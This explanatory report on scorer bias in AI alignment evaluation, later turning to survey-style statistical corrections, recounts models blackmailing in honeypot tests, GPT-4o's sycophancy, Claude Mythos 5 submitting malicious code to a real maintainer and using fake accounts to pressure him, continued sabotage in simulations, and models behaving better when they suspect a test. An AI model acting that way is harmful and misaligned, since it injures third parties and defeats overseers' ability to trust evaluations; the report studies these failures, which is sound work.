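|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, well-behaved answers | 30 million | 15% |
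| Similar scenarios, answers that also discuss values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to act openly and within established rules, to get answers that discussed values. They removed those instructions before training. The improvement from 15% to 3% suggests that the reasons in an answer mattered more than the good behaviour alone.

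The last two datasets gave equally good results on the honeypot tests. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment with different situations. Training on scenarios like the honeypots produced a gain of about 21 points on the honeypot tests but roughly no reduction in misbehaviour on the broader assessment, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score.

The released models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypot-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

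Other training also carried over to the honeypots. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. The benefit of the constitutional documents persisted in separate runs that continued with reinforcement learning.

The broader assessment showed that the gain depended on familiar scenarios, much as an audit test in a school can show that a rise in scores depends on familiar questions. This does not measure a scorer's bias, because the training and the honeypot tests used the same type of scenario and may or may not have used the same judge. An unrelated judge who graded only honeypots would probably have confirmed the full 21-point gain. An evaluator therefore needs new scenarios as well as a new judge.

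Preference leakage could still explain some of the advice dataset's success. Claude drafted the dilemmas, answered them and then rewrote the answers to fit the constitution. The rewriting was crucial, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% without it. If a Claude model also judged the broader assessment, as in Anthropic's usual audits, it may have favoured answers in the style of those rewrites. The honeypot results are less vulnerable, because judging whether a model sent a blackmail message depends little on the judge's preferences.

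Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the training answers with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training. This worked even less well than selecting them with an LLM judge, which produced the 15% in the table. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poorly calibrated about how an AI should behave in such dilemmas.

### User approval as reward and test

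In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and bad ideas. OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). Among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

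The update's scores on OpenAI's usual offline tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

The offline tests missed the problem because of a gap in coverage, which could happen with any scorer. The user trial is closer to an example of common method bias, because both the trial and the new reward measured people's immediate approval. The expert testers used a different method, open-ended conversation, and came closest to noticing the problem. OpenAI did not publish the figures needed to calculate a retained share.

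OpenAI then made sycophancy part of both training and testing. According to its system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a fall of 64%. In early trials with real users, sycophancy became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The similar declines suggest that the improvement was not limited to the test prompts. But the scorer used in training, or a related one, may also have produced these measurements.

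### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. It judged the reasoning models at least as well aligned as its own, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing to help simulated users with harmful projects.

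Some of Anthropic's tests used investigators based on Claude. If these strongly favoured Claude models, Claude should have scored better than o3, but it generally did not. This is evidence against a large, simple bias, although o3 might have led by more with a neutral investigator.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they followed a developer's instructions well when a user's message contradicted those instructions. They were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more mistakes.

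The companies' ranking on the factual questions depends on how a scorer weighs refusals against errors. A developer that trains a model to be cautious will probably also write tests that reward caution, and an outside tester with different priorities can show the drawbacks of that caution. A lower score from the outside tester would then reflect disagreement about what counts as good behaviour, as well as any bias in the developer's scorer.

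The exchange can't provide a retained share because the companies did not grade a common set of answers. OpenAI also cautioned that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, since each company knew its own models better and had different access to them.

### The 2026 security incident

Two detailed accounts describe the same behaviour in a more recent case. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing models' hacking skills. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute runs these tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. On 28 July, its security team saw data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor.

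Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the test and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The first sign of trouble was unusual network traffic, evidence that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

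AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October, and they agree on the main facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic did not play down the behaviour, calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". But the two teams discussed their findings during the work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had investigated fully separately.

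Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The table shows their results alongside Anthropic's general assessments of the same models in its system cards.

| Model | Anthropic's assessment | Attempted deliveries in AISI's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Roughly comparable to Mythos 5 | 8% |
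| Mythos 5 | Roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Best so far on the automated audit | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | 0.3% |

The two sources agree that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were better than Mythos 5. They differ over Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found about equally well aligned. Part of the difference may be technical, since Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. But even if all of its roughly 16 attempts came from the other 47 runs, the rate in those runs would be 34%, still far below 60%.

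The gap between 8% and 60% does not measure common method bias, because the testers used different tasks. Anthropic's assessment combines many kinds of behaviour, while AISI measured one. AISI designed its scenarios after the incident, around the behaviour that Mythos 5 had shown, so a high rate for that model was to be expected even if the model is average overall.

AISI's tests also relied on Anthropic's technology. Claude Opus 5 ran the simulations and classified all the results, including its own, and the simulations used Petri, an auditing tool that came from Anthropic. AISI was therefore an independent institution without an independent scorer. This probably matters little for the attack rates, because an attempt to deliver malicious code is fairly easy to recognise. It could matter more for judgments about a model's reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues reported that Mythos 5 gave more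 invalid justifications than the other models they compared, based on counts made by Opus 5. However, the researchers defined the 15 types of invalid justification themselves, which left Opus 5 less to decide.

AISI's earlier tests of Mythos Preview similarly differed from Anthropic's assessment. *Section 4a*, another third-party summary of the system card, reports that Anthropic had called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released. In UK AISI's simulations of research work at an AI company, the model actively continued sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. AISI advises caution about these results because its methods are still in development and cover only some kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic had also warned that Mythos Preview probably posed more alignment-related risk than its earlier models, because greater capability can make rare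 failures more harmful.

Outside findings influenced Anthropic's conclusions. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Asking a model and watching it act

The best comparison of two instruments in this evidence comes from AISI's investigation, because the tester, the model and the situation stayed the same. Järviniemi and colleagues summarized the record of the original attack up to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The test software normally does this when a record gets too long. They also added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was real. In some runs the model then continued its task with simulated tools. In others, the researchers asked it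 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in each of 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

As the clarifications accumulated, Mythos 5 would have improved steadily on an evaluation that only asked questions, but not on one that measured its actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed the same kind of gap, though it depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, they found a clear gap in only three models.

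Much alignment training uses conversations, and Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's failures in the honeypots to too little training with tools. A developer who trains mainly on conversations and then tests with questions could therefore overestimate how safely the model will act on a long task, even with an unrelated judge. Järviniemi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Mythos 5, but they could not test it because they lacked the necessary details of the model's training.

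### Why the newer models did better

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer Claude models attacked less because they were better trained or because they more often recognised the test. Models that suspect a test may behave better than they would in ordinary use, which weakens evaluations by developers and outside testers alike.

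In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test only 2% of the time, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to better alignment. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that Anthropic also found signs that test awareness affected a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises the system card for giving little indication of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

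UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in tests before its release, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In the later comparison by Järviniemi and colleagues, Astra attempted to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but it also stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Most of the other models said this in fewer than 10% of runs. The simulation was therefore a different kind of test for Astra, so its 32% is not directly comparable with the 60% for Mythos 5.

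Regrading the existing transcripts would avoid some of these problems. AISI has saved thousands of simulated runs from eight models. If a judge from a third developer classified the same runs, task, access and test awareness would be the same for both graders, so any systematic disagreement with Opus 5 would come from the graders. People would still need to check a sample of the disagreements to find out which grader was right.

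## Statistical corrections with marker variables and measured style

A developer who has only the training scorer's ratings could try to estimate how much of a gain is bias and subtract it. Survey researchers often face the same problem, because they can't easily go back and collect answers from a second source. Many use a marker variable, which is a question in the same format as the rest of the survey but on an unrelated subject, such as a person's attitude towards the colour blue. That attitude should have nothing to do with, say, the quality of the person's manager, so if ratings of the two correlate, the likely cause is the form or the way the person fills in forms.

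### The marker adjustment

Lindell and Whitney introduced the original version in 2001. If $r$ is the observed correlation between two measures and $r_M$ is the marker's correlation with them, the adjusted correlation is

$$r_{\text{adj}} = \frac{r - r_M}{1 - r_M}$$

If the observed correlation is 0.45 and the marker correlation is 0.20, the corrected correlation is (0.45 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.31. The subtraction removes the part of the correlation that comes from the shared method, and the division adjusts for the smaller variance left in each measure. Both steps assume that the method contributes the same share of variance to every measure, including the marker.

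The adjustment does not correct for random error. In the earlier example of management and job performance, the method accounts for 24% of each measure, so an ideal marker would correlate at 0.24 with both. The adjustment would lower the observed correlation from 0.445 to 0.27, which is further from the true value of 0.5. Cote and Buckley used the same 0.27 as their baseline. The adjustment can therefore help show whether a relationship exists, but the adjusted figure may be a poor estimate of its strength.

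Podsakoff and colleagues cite three criteria for a good marker. The researcher should choose it before the analysis, it should have no theoretical link to the variables under study, and it should resemble them in content and format. The last two are hard to satisfy together. A question about colours is unrelated to management, but few people would change their answer to please an employer, so the marker would miss that source of bias.

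Researchers often choose marker variables badly. *Marker Variable Choice, Reporting, and Interpretation* reviewed 398 articles and 41 dissertations and found inappropriate markers and too little information about how researchers had chosen them. *Common Method Variance in IS Research* applied the marker technique to 216 published correlations from information systems research. It estimated that common method bias inflated the correlations by about 0.10 or less, and most of the significant ones stayed significant. But a marker that misses part of the bias will also produce a low estimate, so poor marker choice makes some reassuring results like these harder to trust.

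*Method Variance and Marker Variables* (Williams, Hartman and Cavazotte, 2010) developed a version of the marker correction that uses confirmatory factor analysis, which treats each trait as an unobserved factor behind several questions. The researcher adds a factor for the marker and compares models in which it has no effect on the other questions, the same effect on all of them, or a different effect on each. Finally, the researcher checks whether the relationship between the main factors changes. This version allows for random error and lets the method affect some measures more than others. *Ideal, Nonideal, and No-Marker Variables* (Williams and O'Boyle, 2015) defended it against an earlier critique.

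Podsakoff and colleagues point out a limitation of marker variables that better statistics can't remove. Some biases connect two particular variables, as when people assume that charismatic leaders are effective. That assumption doesn't affect people's opinions of the colour blue, so a marker that meets the criteria, such as those opinions, can't detect it.

### Corrections without a marker

Harman's test, the most common check in survey research, needs no marker variable, but it does not correct the results. The original version has a high threshold, so it detects only very strong bias. In a newer version, researchers compare a one-factor model with their intended model and take a worse fit for the single factor as a sign that bias is not a problem. But a worse fit shows only that the survey measured more than one thing, and all of those things could still contain method variance. A single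 factor can also dominate without method bias if the traits are closely related.

Another approach adds an unmeasured method factor, which influences every question in the model but has no questions of its own. It absorbs whatever the answers have in common beyond the main factors, which can include real relationships. Podsakoff and colleagues cite a simulation in which the technique correctly identified whether method variance was present only about 41% of the time. In another simulation, a variant of the technique estimated almost no bias, whether the simulated bias was large or absent. Spector, Rosen and colleagues found that when bias has several sources, modelling it as one factor can be worse than ignoring it.

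An LLM judge's ratings have the same problem. If its scores for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity all rise together after training, a factor analysis of those scores alone can't show whether the answers improved in every respect or only made a better overall impression.

### A marker for AI feedback

A marker for alignment would have to be something the training scorer rates but training can't have improved. In an invented example, a developer trains a policy on an LLM judge's scores, and the judge's average helpfulness rating rises by 0.8 points on a 10-point scale. The developer then collects several hundred human-written answers and has another model rewrite them to match the trained policy's tone, layout and typical length without changing their content. The judge rates both versions.

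Suppose the judge rates the rewritten answers 0.3 points higher than the originals, even though they are no more helpful. If the policy's new style raised its score by the same amount, the adjusted gain is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 points, or 62% of the reported gain. This adjustment uses subtraction instead of Lindell and Whitney's formula because a gain is a difference between averages, not a correlation.

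Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, used similar rewrites to test judges for 12 kinds of bias. For some of these biases, GPT-4o altered an answer while trying to preserve its meaning and correctness, for example by making it longer without adding information or by attaching an invented book citation. The researchers then measured how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. Because some verdicts change by chance, they had each judge repeat the comparison with no alteration.

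The developer in the example would need a similar control, a second set of rewrites in the untrained model's style. Comparing the two sets would cancel out any effect of rewriting itself, such as better spelling, and would match the change in style that the policy went through. If the untrained model already used many headings, comparing the trained style with plain human prose would exaggerate the bonus.

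Even then, the correction requires that style affects the human-written answers and the policy's answers equally. If the human-written answers already score 9 out of 10, their scores have little room to rise, and the marker will be too small. The judge may also give more credit for a confident tone when it can't check the content. Some style changes are also real improvements. If the new layout makes answers easier to use, subtracting the full 0.3 points removes part of the true gain.

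The assumption fails most seriously when training has exploited errors specific to the target trait. Suppose the policy has learned to invent supporting evidence, which the judge accepts without checking. Of the 0.8-point gain, 0.3 comes from style, 0.3 from invented evidence and 0.2 from better answers. The rewritten human answers contain no invented evidence, because the rewriting did not change their content, so the marker is still 0.3 and the adjusted gain is still 0.5, two and a half times the true gain of 0.2.

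Errors like this are common. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges used in training gave credit for things an answer never stated, and at least half of the preference leakage that Li and colleagues measured remained after style was removed. There is therefore good reason to doubt a gain when the marker rises as much as the target trait, though little change in the marker is only weak evidence that the gain is real.

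### Measuring length and style directly

If a developer already suspects a particular cause, such as length, measuring it is usually better than looking for a marker. Podsakoff and colleagues consider directly measured method factors the most useful of the statistical techniques, and they cite one study in which controlling for such a factor appeared to reduce bias more than a marker did. Survey researchers have measured moods and the wish to give socially desirable answers as method factors. Williams and McGonagle's *Four Research Designs and a Comprehensive Analysis Strategy* describes a design that combines measured causes, a marker and an unmeasured factor.

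The best-known example in AI evaluation is length control. AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncorrected because people also preferred longer answers in their data. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers in ways that people probably would not have rewarded. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

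They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. In simplified notation, the predicted probability that model $m$ beats the baseline on question $x$ is

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\!\frac{\Delta L}{s} + \psi_m \gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's general advantage, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word matters less when one answer is already much longer than the other. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of the question. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all the questions gives the corrected win rate.

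The correction was tested by asking models to answer concisely, normally or in detail. The table compares the win rates for concise and detailed answers.

| Model | Original win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |

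The correction removed nearly all the variation for Mixtral and most of it for GPT-4 Turbo, but for Claude 2.1 the range shrank only from 15 to 12 points. The detailed instruction may have made Claude's answers better as well as longer, or the regression may have missed part of the length effect. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this improvement was inconclusive (p = 0.07). Open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback dropped the most places in the ranking, as one would expect if they had exploited the bias.

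*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports results that seem to contradict this. It compares three sets of GPT-4 answers with the usual AlpacaEval baseline.

| GPT-4's answers | Human win rate | Uncorrected judge | Length-controlled judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Quality-enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

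The uncorrected judge is within about 5 points of the human raters in every row, while the length-controlled figure is off by up to 24. But length control estimates the preference between answers of equal length, and the human raters saw answers of different lengths. When the researchers matched each answer with a baseline answer of similar length, the human win rates became 29.6, 56.0 and 58.9, which differ from the length-controlled figures by about 6, 2 and 10 points.

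Whether length control overcorrects therefore depends partly on whether people's preference for longer answers counts as quality. Longer answers often contain more useful information. In the matched comparison, the judge was within about 1 point of the human raters without any regression adjustment, so changing the comparison worked better than correcting the scores afterwards.

Length control may also fail for a heavily trained policy. If all its answers are much longer than the baseline's, the length term is nearly the same for every question, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the model's general advantage. Dubois and colleagues also added a weak penalty on large length effects, to stop developers from shortening their model's bad answers so that the correction attributes the poor results to length. With uniformly long answers, this penalty would push the regression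 towards attributing the policy's advantage to real quality.

The same regression can include other features, such as headings and lists. This is usually called style control, and it can only correct for features that someone has thought to count. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested policies that wrote text aimed at the judge, and those policies still scored highly on Arena-Hard even though its scores included a style adjustment.

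### Breaking down a reward judge

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used measured style to examine the training signal. They trained 11 small and medium-sized models with reinforcement learning in three simulated settings: therapy conversations, requests for advice about harmful behaviour, and political questions. The reward was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's prediction of how satisfied each simulated user would be. Half the users wanted encouragement for a bad idea or agreement with their politics. A different model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the answers for harm, so that a policy could not do well merely by satisfying the judge it had trained on.

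The researchers then used regression to explain the reward for 15,636 answers to the users who wanted encouragement or agreement. They started with the harm score, which for political questions measured agreement with the user's ideology, and then added linguistic features such as length, expressions of caution and questions to the user.

| Setting | Variance in reward explained by harm score | With linguistic features added |
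|---|---|---|
| Therapy conversations | 5% | 24% |
| Advice about harmful behaviour | 29% | 48% |
| Political questions | 65% | 70% |

Refusals and expressions of caution lowered the reward in all three settings. Asking the user questions raised it in the therapy and advice settings. Words such as "however" raised it on political questions, which the researchers had not expected. Many answers mentioned the opposing view first and then explained why the user was right.

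A developer could turn this into a rough correction by multiplying each feature's effect by how much the feature changed during training. If one more standard deviation of questions adds 0.2 standard deviations of reward, and training increased questions by one standard deviation, then 0.2 standard deviations of the gain come from asking questions. Some of that may be legitimate, since a good adviser asks questions. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates describe only the answers these policies wrote. Because they chose the features after reading answers whose reward and harm score disagreed, the same regression might explain less on new data.

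To check the evaluation judge, the three researchers rated 150 answers without seeing its scores. Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and the average of two researchers was 0.786, compared with 0.807 for the third researcher. The judge's overall agreement is impressive, but it looks higher because it combines three settings with different levels of harm. In the advice setting alone, alpha was 0.640 for the judge and 0.796 for the third researcher. The judge's average harm score in that setting was 2.5 out of 5, while the researchers' was 3.3.

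Eshuijs and colleagues argue that a constant error like this cancels out because their main measure is the difference in harm between answers to the two kinds of user. This holds only if the judge is equally lenient with answers to both kinds. Of the 150 checked answers, 142 were to users who wanted encouragement or agreement, so the check provides little evidence of how lenient the judge is with answers to the other kind.

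The researchers checked the reward judge only against a second language model, and agreement was low. They suggest that predicting a user's satisfaction is a subjective task.

### Using human scores as a reference

Human ratings make it possible to estimate a judge's bias without listing the features behind it. *Play Favorites* does this for self-preference. Nine language models answered 596 prompts and rated one another's answers, and three trained annotators rated each answer too. A regression then predicted the judge's score $J$ from the average human score $H$:

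$$J = \alpha + \beta H + \gamma\,\text{own} + \lambda\,\text{family} + \text{error}$$

The variable "own" is 1 when the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 when another model from its family did. $\gamma$ is the extra score a judge gives its own answers compared with others that people rate equally good. The full version also allows for differences between judges and between the qualities they rate.

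The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B rated its own too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, but average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1, so a bias of about 0.02 could change which model ranked first. The results were similar when judges from other families replaced the human raters.

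The judges rated longer answers higher, but this association almost disappeared once the regression included the human scores. In these data, people and judges apparently rewarded length about equally. The method assumes that they share all biases other than self-preference and family preference. If a judge favors long answers more than people do but writes short ones itself, the regression will underestimate its self-preference.

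To study training, a developer could replace "own" with a variable that is 1 for the trained policy's answers and 0 for the untrained model's. The coefficient $\gamma$ would then be the extra credit the judge gives trained answers that people consider no better. But noise in the human scores distorts this estimate. In the constructed example, the judge reports a gain of 0.8 points. Suppose the true gain is 0.5, half of the variation in human scores within each group is noise, and $\beta$ would be 1 without that noise. The regression then halves $\beta$, so it adjusts for only 0.25 points of real improvement and counts the remaining 0.55 as bias, although the true bias is 0.3.

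Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by correcting averages directly. The judge scores a large set of outputs and people score a small random sample of them. The estimate of the average human score is

$$\overline{J}_{\text{all}} + \overline{(H-J)}_{\text{sample}}$$

Suppose the judge gives 10,000 of a trained model's answers an average score of 6.8, and people rate a random 200 of them 0.5 points lower on average than the judge does. The corrected estimate is 6.3. If the judge gives the untrained model's answers an average of 6.0, and people rate a random sample of them 0.2 points lower, the corrected estimate is 5.8. The estimated gain from training is therefore 0.5 points, compared with 0.8 using the judge's scores alone. The corrected estimates are right on average however biased the judge is, as long as people rate a random sample of each model's answers.

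The judge's scores are used to make the estimate more precise. If human and judge scores both have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.8, the standard error for each model is 0.046. With 200 human ratings alone it would be 0.071, and reaching 0.046 would take about 480 ratings. At a correlation of 0.4, the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.078, which is worse than using the human ratings alone. Giving the judge's scores less weight solves that problem. *Play Favorites* recommends sampling separately for each quality and for answers from inside and outside the judge's family, which reduces the uncertainty further.

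### Why a calibration expires

Human ratings collected before training can go out of date, just as a judge's measured error rates can. In the example, they would show only that people rate the untrained model's answers 0.2 points lower than the judge does. Subtracting 0.2 from both averages would leave the inflated gain of 0.8 points unchanged.

A calibration curve, which predicts the human score from the judge's score, does better in the special case where answers are selected only by the judge's score, as in best-of-$n$ sampling. In the earlier worked example, quality accounts for half of the variance in the judge's scores, so each extra point from the judge predicts half a point of quality. The best of 16 answers scores 1.77 on average, and the curve correctly predicts 0.88 points of quality. The curve still works because, among answers with a given score, this selection doesn't change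 the proportions of good and merely pleasing ones. The ideal result of reinforcement learning with the usual penalty also leaves these proportions unchanged.

Even then, the developer needs enough ratings of high-scoring answers. About 4% of ordinary answers score 1.77 or more, but only about one in 1,700 reaches 3.24, the average for the best of 1,000. A sample of 500 ratings would probably contain no answer that high, so the developer would have to assume that the curve continues in a straight line.

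Actual training also changes the mix of answers that receive each score. Suppose a policy learns a confident tone that adds one point to every score but doesn't improve quality. The old curve would wrongly convert that point into half a point of improvement. Dubois and colleagues describe the same danger for length, which may predict human preferences at first but become less informative once developers optimise against the metric. *Play Favorites* recommends its correction for new outputs "with similar characteristics", but training is meant to change those characteristics.

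Judges can lose accuracy even when nobody trains a model against them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, fine-tuned three language models as judges of competition mathematics, using three training methods for each. The judges trained on answers from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, then judged answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%. Each comparison paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so the right verdict was known.

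Singh and colleagues tested nine judges fine-tuned for the task, and all were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training the judges on newer models' answers instead raised their accuracy on such answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The newer models had not been trained to score well with these judges, so a policy trained directly against a judge could cause a larger drop. A general-purpose model used as a judge without fine-tuning might lose accuracy more slowly.

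A developer who relies on calibration therefore needs fresh human ratings of the trained policy's outputs, and those ratings already provide an estimate of the gain. Podsakoff and colleagues similarly advise survey researchers to prevent common method bias through study design, for example by using a different source for one of the measures, and to use statistical corrections only for a specific biasing factor that they can identify and measure. Under this advice, a developer could correct for answer length but not for a judge's unknown errors about the target trait.

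## Designs with several scorers and several traits

A developer who has to collect new ratings anyway can arrange them to show which part of a score comes from the scorer. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each with several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent validity), and measurements of different traits should differ even when the method is the same (discriminant validity).

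### A worked matrix

Suppose a developer trains a policy on an LLM judge's scores and collects 500 of the policy's answers. The training scorer, a judge from another model family and a panel of people each rate every answer for harmlessness and factual accuracy. The correlations below are invented. Bold marks correlations between different scorers' ratings of the same trait, and brackets mark each rating's correlation with a repeat of itself.

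| | Training scorer, harmless | Training scorer, accurate | Other judge, harmless | Other judge, accurate | People, harmless | People, accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training scorer, harmless | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Training scorer, accurate | 0.57 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Other judge, harmless | **0.61** | 0.28 | (0.80) | | | |
| Other judge, accurate | 0.28 | **0.61** | 0.40 | (0.80) | | |
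| People, harmless | **0.42** | 0.08 | **0.50** | 0.10 | (0.65) | |
| People, accurate | 0.08 | **0.42** | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.25 | (0.65) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria, which are a series of comparisons. The figures in brackets should be the highest. The bold figures should be well above zero and higher than the correlations between different traits rated by different scorers, which are at most 0.28 here. This matrix passes those tests.

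The bold figures should also exceed the correlation between one scorer's ratings of the two traits. The training scorer does not meet this requirement, because its harmlessness ratings correlate at 0.57 with its own accuracy ratings but at 0.42 with people's harmlessness ratings. People's ratings of the two traits correlate at only 0.25. Something like a confident tone probably raises both of the training scorer's ratings.

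The two judges agree with each other (0.61) more than either agrees with people, but this may not be good evidence for either judge, because their methods appear to be related. If two scorers' methods are unrelated, the correlation formula for trait and method gives $\sqrt{t_x t_y}$ for the same trait and $\rho_T\sqrt{t_x t_y}$ for different traits. Dividing the second by the first gives $\rho_T$, the true correlation between harmlessness and accuracy, so the ratio should be the same for every pair of scorers. It is about 0.2 when people are paired with either judge, but 0.28 / 0.61, or 0.46, for the two judges.

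The excess measures what the judges' methods share. Let $v$ be the part of their agreement that comes from the trait and $c$ the part that comes from shared method. Then

$$v + c = 0.61 \qquad\qquad 0.2\,v + c = 0.28$$

which gives a $v$ of about 0.41 and a $c$ of about 0.20. Roughly a third of the judges' agreement is shared bias.

This calculation assumes that the shared bias affects both traits equally. If both judges accept invented sources as evidence of accuracy, only their agreement about accuracy rises, and the test can fail to detect the bias. A bias that the judges share with people raises every correlation between the traits, so it looks like a real link between harmlessness and accuracy.

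The matrix also doesn't show how strict each scorer is, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge's scores correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average scores of the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. Sunkavalli also found that a judge's overall impression of an essay influenced its marks for different aspects of that essay. This effect was not convincingly stronger than in trained human raters, and asking for each mark in a separate call halved it.

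### Matrices for language models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the matrix to public benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, kept the 48 that ranked the models reliably, and labelled each with a concept such as reasoning, refusal or bias. If the labels are accurate, benchmarks with the same label should rank the models similarly.

For refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label were near or below zero. Desai and colleagues caution that these concepts may have several dimensions, in which case low agreement does not necessarily mean bad measurement.

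In a regression covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. When formats were classed only as LLM judge or other, the coefficient was 0.526 for a shared format and −0.058 for a shared concept. When multiple-choice tests and written answers checked against a key were also treated as separate formats, the coefficients were 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept.

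This looks like a large method effect, but it may not all come from the judges. Tasks that need a judge are usually open-ended, and models that do well on them may have different strengths from models that do well on other tasks. Grading the same answers in both formats would have separated the judge's effect from the task's, but nobody did this.

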